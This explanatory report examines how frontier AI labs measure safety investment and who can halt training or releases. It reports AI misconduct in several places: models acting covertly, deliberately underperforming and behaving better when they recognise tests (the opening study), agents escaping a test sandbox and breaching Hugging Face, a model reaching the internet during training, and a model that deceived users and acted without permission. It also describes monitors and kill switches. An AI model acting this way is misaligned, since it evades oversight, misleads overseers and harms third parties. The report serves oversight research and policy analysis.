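In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. After the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

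Part of this fall may have occurred because the models recognised the tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it thinks are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 50% to 95%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 11% to 2.9%, although the model is no safer in real use.

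In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more awareness of being tested. This safeguard is useful but relies on what the model writes, so it would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

### Measuring a company's own marginal return

To estimate its own marginal return on safety work, a company would have to vary the amount deliberately. It could choose several similar failures, randomly assign extra researcher-weeks or chip-hours to some of them, and compare the results. Measuring progress at several levels of staff time or compute would show where returns begin to fall.

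An experiment would also need to measure failures in real use, for example by checking random samples of conversations from before and after a fix. Detecting a fall from one failure in 1,000 conversations to one in 2,000 by ordinary statistical standards would require about 47,000 conversations from each period. Detecting a fall from one in a million to one in two million would require about 47 million from each.

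The company should weigh the benefit against the staff time spent building tests, any extra monitoring and the harmless requests that the model now refuses. It should also repeat the measurement after further training and on its next model, because a fix is worth more the longer it lasts. If $100,000 of extra work prevented 20 harmful conversations per million and the fix lasted for 500 million conversations, preventing each harmful conversation would cost $10. Managers could compare this with the harm each one causes and with the cost of preventing it in other ways.

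This calculation doesn't work for a disaster that has never happened. The company could instead plant problems in test models, as Marks and colleagues did, and measure how many more its auditors find with extra time, staff or access. It would still have to judge how closely the planted problems resemble the ones it fears.

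## Counts of safety staff, compute and publications

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with data on the share of its research that AI systems perform and how it oversees those systems.

### What Anthropic counted

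Anthropic's safety work included alignment research, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic counted jobs that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so it considers the 6% safety share conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). For research that AI agents carried out, the safety share was about 12%.

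The two percentages imply that the agents used at most half of the R&D compute. If they used exactly half, their 12% would account for the whole 6%, leaving nothing for safety research led by people. If they used a quarter, 4% of the remaining compute went to safety. The higher share among agents is weak evidence that automation favours safety research, because it may only mean that the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work, fell outside the agents' part.

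Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A researcher might spend a month reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception and use less compute than an afternoon of model training. Safety work could therefore account for a much larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its compute.

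A single week may also be unusual. If a large training run used 20% of R&D compute that week and its chips were then switched to serving customers, the safety share would rise from 6% to 7.5% without any additional safety work. Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, which would show whether the July figure was typical. It expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

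The 6% figure was Anthropic's own estimate when it was published. The company said it would bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have, and have them monitor such figures.

The nonprofit METR completed a separate review in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it does not confirm the safety share. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work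 harder to check. An outside review of compute shares could have the same problem, because a detailed breakdown would show competitors which research Anthropic considers most promising.

### From research compute to all compute

Anthropic's filing for its share sale makes a rough conversion possible. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). As Gan noted, that leaves at least 73% for everything else. If that whole 73% were R&D, safety's share of all compute would be

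0.06 × 0.73 = 0.044, or about 4.4%

However, the 73% includes free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost up to $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use. With the 66% figure, the safety share falls to 4.0%. Internal use may include work unrelated to research, such as accounting, so the true safety share could be even lower.

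The periods don't match either, because the 6% is from July and the spending figures cover January to June. Anthropic's compute was growing quickly. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the average for the first two quarters. If all of the additional spending served paying customers, everything else would have fallen to about 33% of the total, and a 6% safety share of that would be 2.0% of all compute. If none of it did, the result would be 5.3%. The 4.4% is therefore a reasonable middle figure, but the range around it is wide.

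Even over the same period, a team's share of chip time can differ from its share of spending. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If safety researchers mostly ran their experiments on older, cheaper machines, their share of spending would be smaller than their share of chip time.

Estimates for other companies show how much the choice of total matters. Epoch AI separated R&D compute from the compute used to serve customers at three developers in 2025. The last column of the table applies Anthropic's 6% to all three as an illustration only.

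| Developer and period | R&D as a share of compute spending | Safety share of all compute, if 6% of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 3.6% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | 4.7% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 95% | 5.7% |

Z.ai would appear to do more than 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, only because it served few customers. The Anthropic row is also less reliable than the others because Epoch AI based it on press reports of the company's finances. Those reports implied $6.8 billion of compute spending for the year, but the company later reported $7.33 billion in a filing.

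OpenAI's 2023 pledge used yet another total, the compute it had secured by then. As Gan notes, the company promised 20% of that amount over four years, not 20% of the compute it would own later.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion a year later. Even if safety's share had fallen from 20% to 6% over that period, the safety compute budget would have grown by about half.

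### Where safety research ends

Because many projects serve both safety and capability, Anthropic's share depends on the rule it used to sort them.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish audited accounts of their compute so that outsiders can verify an agreed slowdown. They would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's rule for evenly balanced projects appears less strict, since it suggests that a project mainly about safety counts as safety work even if it also improves capability somewhat.

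Suppose a company uses 3% of its R&D compute on pure safety research, 3% on safety research that helps capability a little, 4% on projects that serve both equally, and 90% on capability. Dean and Larsen's rule would give a safety share of at most 3%. Anthropic's rule would give 6%, and a company that also counted the projects that serve both equally could report 10%.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also favour a strict rule. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to get around it, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting capability research, but a count based on them would understate safety work, especially work that depends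 more on staff than on compute.

Westover and Sheffield would leave narrow product development out of the capability total, so research outside that category may include product development as well as safety research. A company that reported only "capability" and "other" would therefore not show how much of its research was on safety.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a disclosure. Capability research takes 64% of compute, non-capability research 4%, and the classifiers that look for misuse another 4%. Customers take 21%, including 2% whose conversations the company later uses for training, and 7% of the chips are idle. If all the non-capability research were about safety, the safety share could be any of these:

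| What counts as safety work | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4.0% |
| Research only | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Research and classifiers | Compute in use | 8.6% |

A company could more than double its reported share by choosing the last row instead of the first, without reallocating any compute or saying anything false.

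### How an auditor could check the figures

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and an outside auditor would verify the result. The company might publish its allocation every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random, weighted by the compute they used.

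Sampling could work well against large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute labelled non-capability went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one capability project about 96% of the time. But the auditor would also have to recognise it as capability research, perhaps from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen think a determined company could evade their basic method. With additional measures, they think the error could be limited to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be precise enough to verify the slowdown in their example, where capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, an error of that size would exceed all of Anthropic's safety research, by the estimates above. An audit could therefore confirm a slowdown but be too imprecise to show whether a company used 3%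 or 6% of its compute for safety.

### Counting publications

Outsiders can count publications without a company's permission. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A program collected the titles and dates. Google's Gemini model then estimated from each title the probabilities that the work was about safety, capability or something else. The study counted a publication as safety research if its probability of being about safety rounded to one, and fitted a smooth curve to each company's share of safety research over time.

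Anthropic's share clearly fell over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The study concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from the period around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

There are too few posts to support much of this. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts were about safety, the 90% margin of error on that share would be about 20 percentage points either way, or about 34 points for OpenAI, which has about six posts a year. Fitting a curve reduces the error by using data from neighbouring years, but the companies' uncertainty ranges still overlap or nearly do.

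The sources also differ between companies. A paper in Google DeepMind's index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share. Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate blog that the study did not include. Anthropic's apparent decline could therefore partly reflect safety posts moving from one website to another, or more publicity for products such as its coding tool.

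Secrecy is a larger problem, because developers seldom publish research that would help competitors build better models but have less reason to hide safety research. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects. Safety would make up 10% of its projects but 47% of its publications. If the company then published 18 capability projects without reassigning any researchers, the safety share of its publications would fall to 31%.

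Each publication also counts equally, whether it took one person a week or 30 people a year. The study acknowledges this and suggests counting research papers instead of blog posts. Weighting each paper by its number of authors would better reflect researchers' time, but it would still miss unpublished work. The study recommends the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better comparison, but that index grades companies on their safety practices, and the grades don't show what share of staff or compute goes to safety.

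### Staff and hiring

Public headcounts, such as the 5,300 employees in Anthropic's filing, usually cover a whole company and do not show how many people do safety work. Outsiders counting safety staff have to rely on job titles, team pages and the names on papers, and then decide who counts as safety staff.

A hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 do research. The researchers include 150 alignment researchers and evaluators, and the company also has 100 security staff. The alignment researchers and evaluators are 3% of all employees and 10% of research staff. Adding the security staff brings the total to 5% of all employees. A newspaper could accurately report any of these percentages as the share of staff who work on safety.

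Job postings are easier to count than staff, and Epoch AI's archive of them shows the shift towards sales at Anthropic and OpenAI. Postings can reveal a change before headcounts do. If safety staff are 10% of a company and 5% of its new hires, their share will fall to 7.5% when the company has doubled in size, even though their number will have grown by half. But one posting may fill several jobs, and a company can also enlarge a safety team by transferring existing staff, which no posting would show.

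Safety's share of a company's budget would combine staff and compute, but few companies publish enough to calculate it. According to Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025. If safety work had received 6% of the compute spending and 10% of the staff spending (both percentages are invented for illustration), it would have cost about $18 million, or 7.1% of the two combined. This share is closer to the compute percentage because Z.ai spent more on compute than on staff.

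Headcounts may also become less informative as AI systems do more of the work. According to Soni, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, or nearly six per employee. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that, according to the company's filing, Claude made 90% of contributions to its code in September, and the average engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was 45 times the 2024 level. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. However, a small safety team with many agents might achieve more than a large one without them, so headcounts need to be reported alongside compute.

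### Why a share does not measure effectiveness

Two companies that each give safety 6% of their R&D compute may reduce risk by very different amounts. One might run thousands of tests that its models recognise as tests, while the other fixes a fault that would have caused serious harm. Returns can also diminish, as they did in the week-long searches by Chen and colleagues.

The safety share can even move in the wrong direction. If a safety team found a way to run the same evaluations with a third of the compute, and capability researchers took over the spare chips, the share would fall from 6% to 2% with no loss of safety work. If the company instead halved its capability research and used the freed chips to serve customers, the share would rise from 6% to 11%. Slowing capability research might well reduce the danger, but the higher share would wrongly suggest that safety researchers had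 nearly twice as much compute.

Readers comparing companies would learn more from the amount of compute and staff time spent on safety, and from what the work achieved, than from a share alone. The table lists the main counts and the total each is measured against.

| Measure | Result | Total | Date | Source | Checked from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | About 6% | Anthropic's R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Not at publication; Anthropic planned outside monitoring |
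| Safety work by AI agents | About 12% | R&D compute used by agents | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic | Not at publication |
| Serving paying customers | At most 27% | Anthropic's compute spending | January–June 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Outside estimate from the company's filing |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 66% | Anthropic's compute spending | January–June 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Outside estimate from the company's filing |
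| Safety work | About 4.4% | All of Anthropic's compute | Mixed periods | Calculated from Anthropic's 6% and Gan's 73% | No |
| R&D compute | 60% | Anthropic's compute spending | 2025 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate from press reports |
| R&D compute | 79% at MiniMax, 95% at Z.ai | Each company's compute spending | Parts of 2025 | Epoch AI | Outside calculation from share-listing documents |
| Safety publications | Falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind | Posts or papers on company websites | Up to 2025 | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Outside count of public titles |
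| Employees | About 5,300, safety staff not separated | Whole of Anthropic | September 2026 | Anthropic's filing, cited by thezvi | Company figure in a public filing |

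## Written rules on who can stop a training run or a release

Outsiders can estimate a developer's staff and compute, but to find out who can stop a training run or a release, they have to start with the company's own rules. Most large developers publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous, the safeguards each one requires, and the people who decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

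METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three early frameworks that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards fell short. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts assign the index's grades.

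### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

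Before a release, staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. It can ask for more tests, propose other safeguards or recommend release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

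He may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. He appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms, and he controls the money for safeguards. The group therefore has only a right to advise, the weakest of the grades of authority described earlier.

Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, so it could halt a release he had approved. But the framework does not require him to wait for either before going ahead.

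OpenAI's rules mostly cover deployment. They also apply to AI agents used only internally if those agents substantially advance the state of the art, and to training if the company expects severe risks during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

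In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule to Astra, a model still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Work that met new security requirements continued, but many other Astra jobs stayed paused.

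However, the written rule is to halt, not to slow down. OpenAI may have regarded its new requirements as the missing Critical standard, in which case it followed the rule. Or it may have reasoned that being unable to rule out a capability did not mean the model had reached it. The second reading fits poorly with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, which describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule it out. The executives who decide which reading applies are the same ones who stand to lose from a halt.

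### The 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for stopping individual jobs.

Each time the model generates a piece of text, small detectors check its internal activity. They pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

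This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The alerted teams only have to remain in doubt to block a run, while the Safety Advisory Group has to argue for more safeguards and can still be overruled. Nobody needs to know that a run is dangerous in order to stop it, which eases the problem of holding a veto without information. OpenAI can accept false alarms here because each one interrupts a single job and does not delay a product. But "expected to" is weaker than "must", and the published rule does not name who may restart the job or overrule the teams.

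At first, the rule covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools such as a web browser. From 7 August it also covered any other use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

On 20 September, a model OpenAI was training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

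OpenAI also tested the new system on the records of the July incident. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if the teams had used their full half hour, they would have had more than a day to spare. This was an easy test, though, because OpenAI had studied that incident while strengthening its monitoring.

OpenAI stops research jobs through Control Room, a system it introduced in November. Each job needs Control Room's permission to get output from a model, and a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, a setting that applied first to frontier research. Either a researcher or the AI model that monitors training can issue the order, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI has therefore given a small part of its stop authority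 to software. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses the system, how many stops were false alarms, or any independent test of it.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power companies use them. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

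The proposed guidelines include written dissents, the ability to pause a run and return to an earlier version of the model, and approval by senior leaders, whom thezvi lists as the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. If all three must agree, the Head of Safety could veto training, a much stronger power than the Safety Advisory Group has over releases. But all three are senior managers, and thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the power to block a run is not limited to one level of management.

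Part of the proposal had become a requirement by November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board committee. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the group to review covered deployments, so OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear which decisions the group must now review.

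### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

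Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more broadly that a halt to AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. He said that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

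The new condition resembles the behaviour of the leading team in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the team takes more precautions when its lead is wide. By adopting it, Anthropic gives up the influence on rivals that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute to a credible commitment, because a pledge that lapses when rivals are close cannot slow them down when it would matter most. However, if rivals would not have responded to the earlier pledge, Anthropic loses little by dropping it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute urged the company to restore the earlier pledge.

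Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive decided jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy. High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The trust is a group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. This gives them influence over who runs the company but not a routine veto over training runs. Version 3.0 changed the conditions for stopping more than it changed these roles. It relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, which help outsiders judge a decision but do not let them block it.

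Anthropic has since adopted a rule on internal use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that after training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security teams may use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

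Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted this. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge by then, and it delayed training because Amodei chose to raise the company's standards, which he was not obliged to do.

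### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows its grades for five of them, with one criticism of each.

| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | Retreated from its pause commitment |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group |
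| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Unclear who can halt deployment independently of executives |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | No mechanism for auditing its framework |
| xAI | F | D | F | No procedure links crossed thresholds to release decisions |

In 2025, Google DeepMind planned for bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. It has since extended its framework to cover internal use and misalignment. But a body that approves responses may not have the power to refuse a release that executives want, and the index's reviewers could not tell which body, if any, had that power. They recommended a dedicated executive risk officer and an independent audit.

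Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, left decisions to senior managers and said the company would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level. The index counts Meta among the companies that later weakened such pledges. It also says Meta has enforced an agreement barring criticism of the company, which undermines an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. Employees who fear legal action are less likely to report that managers ignored a threshold.

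The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A threshold has little effect if no one has to act when it is crossed.

These grades are expert judgements, and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence. Of the five companies in the table, only xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so its grade may partly reflect the missing answers. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule and Anthropic announced its waiting period.

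### What outsiders can require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe the internal governance that ensures compliance, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law lets each company write its own rules for stopping a training run or a release, and it gives no official the power to halt a training run. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic spent on operations every 40 minutes in 2025.

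Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking those risks, and give the people responsible appropriate staff, money, information and compute. This is a rare outside rule about the resources a developer allocates to safety, but it sets no minimum. A company could comply by allocating 2% of its compute or 20%, if it can defend the figure as appropriate. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

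OpenAI says it meets both sets of requirements through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework names the companies responsible, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and gives the Irish company's board oversight of the risks for EU purposes. It contains no figures for safety staff, budget or compute. Its threshold for harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, which is lower than the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

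The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law has a weaker stopping rule than its *Preparedness Framework*. The top tier for cyber capability has almost the same wording as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical level, but without the instruction to halt development. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the California framework says only that OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. Because the promise to halt development appears in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI describes as going beyond current legal requirements in places, OpenAI could probably weaken that promise without changing the California framework.

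In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risk, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Governments have stopped releases without any of these rules. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to order the company to suspend the model, according to the *AI Safety Index*. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards. Such interventions can be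 powerful, but they rely on laws written for other purposes, and developers cannot easily predict them when planning a training run.

### Embedded evaluators and a regulator's veto

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic promised in September to bring in such evaluators, and it let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff for their review. Embedded evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release themselves. But like the internal auditors that Schuett proposes, they can tell a board what executives left out, and they could also tell a regulator. They can do this only if they are free to report what they find, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

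Amodei proposed on 30 November to combine this access with a veto held outside the company. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. Regulators could then block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable. He argued that voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single developer that ignores them could endanger the public.

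OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. They would base the thresholds on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator that relied on these scores could block a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one.

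Both proposals would bind the companies that made them and their competitors. OpenAI argues that common standards would remove the disadvantage that more careful developers now face. Like other calls for regulation, the proposals therefore don't show how much authority the executives would give up if their rivals kept theirs.

### Why companies leave the decision with executives

The companies argue, in part, that safety staff achieve more when they help build a model than when they judge it at the end. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. An executive who runs both can reassign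 engineers to fix a fault, which a committee with only a veto cannot do. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive likewise both decides on a release and funds the safeguards it needs.

Executives also have to weigh matters outside a safety committee's expertise, such as the benefits customers would lose and what a less careful rival would do with the extra time. They do sometimes stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests showed that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

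These are good arguments against giving a safety committee an unlimited veto, but weaker ones for letting a chief executive override the committee before the board has heard of the disagreement. OpenAI could leave the final decision to its chief executive but require him to bring any override to the board before the release. That would delay only the contested cases and let the board act while stopping is still easy.

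### Formal powers and their recorded use

Written rules don't show whether people follow them when stopping is expensive. Knowing how often OpenAI's leadership has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice would help, although a low number would be as hard to interpret as a veto that has never been used.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rule led to a recorded stop. Altman described the GPT-6.1 Astra decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users, and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as his company's choice. In both cases the executives wanted to stop. Formal stop authority matters most when a safety body wants to stop and the executives do not, and none of the company decisions in the table is known to have involved that conflict.

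| Rule or body | Who assesses or recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Training and internal use | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework* | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board, whose Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions | Some internal agents; training if severe risk is expected or capability is Critical | Slowed work on Astra, August 2026 |
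| OpenAI: 30-minute rule | Monitoring system | Safety, security and research teams | Not specified | Training, evaluations and internal use with tools | Review began within 18 minutes, September 2026; an 11-day stop followed |
| OpenAI: safety cases | Staff running the job | Research lead, Head of Safety and Chief Scientist, as proposed | Board committee has oversight | Frontier RL runs and research with agents | No refusals reported |
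| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Staff and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Board | Both, but without the earlier pause pledge | Pretraining delayed by six weeks, November 2026; not attributed to the policy |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | Internal councils | Unclear | Unclear | Internal use covered | None reported |
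| Meta: safety framework | Internal reviewers | Senior managers (2025 version) | No outside body | Pledge to stop development since weakened | None reported |
| xAI: safety framework | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No procedure linking thresholds to decisions | None reported |
| US Commerce Department: export controls | Government officials | Government officials | Courts | Used against releases | Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 |
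| Amodei's proposed law | Agencies or licensed testers | Regulators | Not specified | Both | Not in force |

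## Interviews, surveys and evidence from banks and NASA

Executives wanted the stops described above, so those cases show little about what happens when safety staff object and managers want to go ahead. Researchers have studied that conflict by interviewing AI ethics staff and by examining risk staff at banks and NASA, where the records go back much further.

### AI ethics staff and the teams they advised

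*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics, and about 40 hours spent at industry talks and workshops in 2022. Much of this work concerned fairness, for example whether a model makes more errors for some groups of people than for others.

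In 2019, 11 of the 26 people did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed belonged to dedicated teams, but these teams usually could not require changes before a launch. They had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. Most product teams were friendly, but some still replied that they had to launch.

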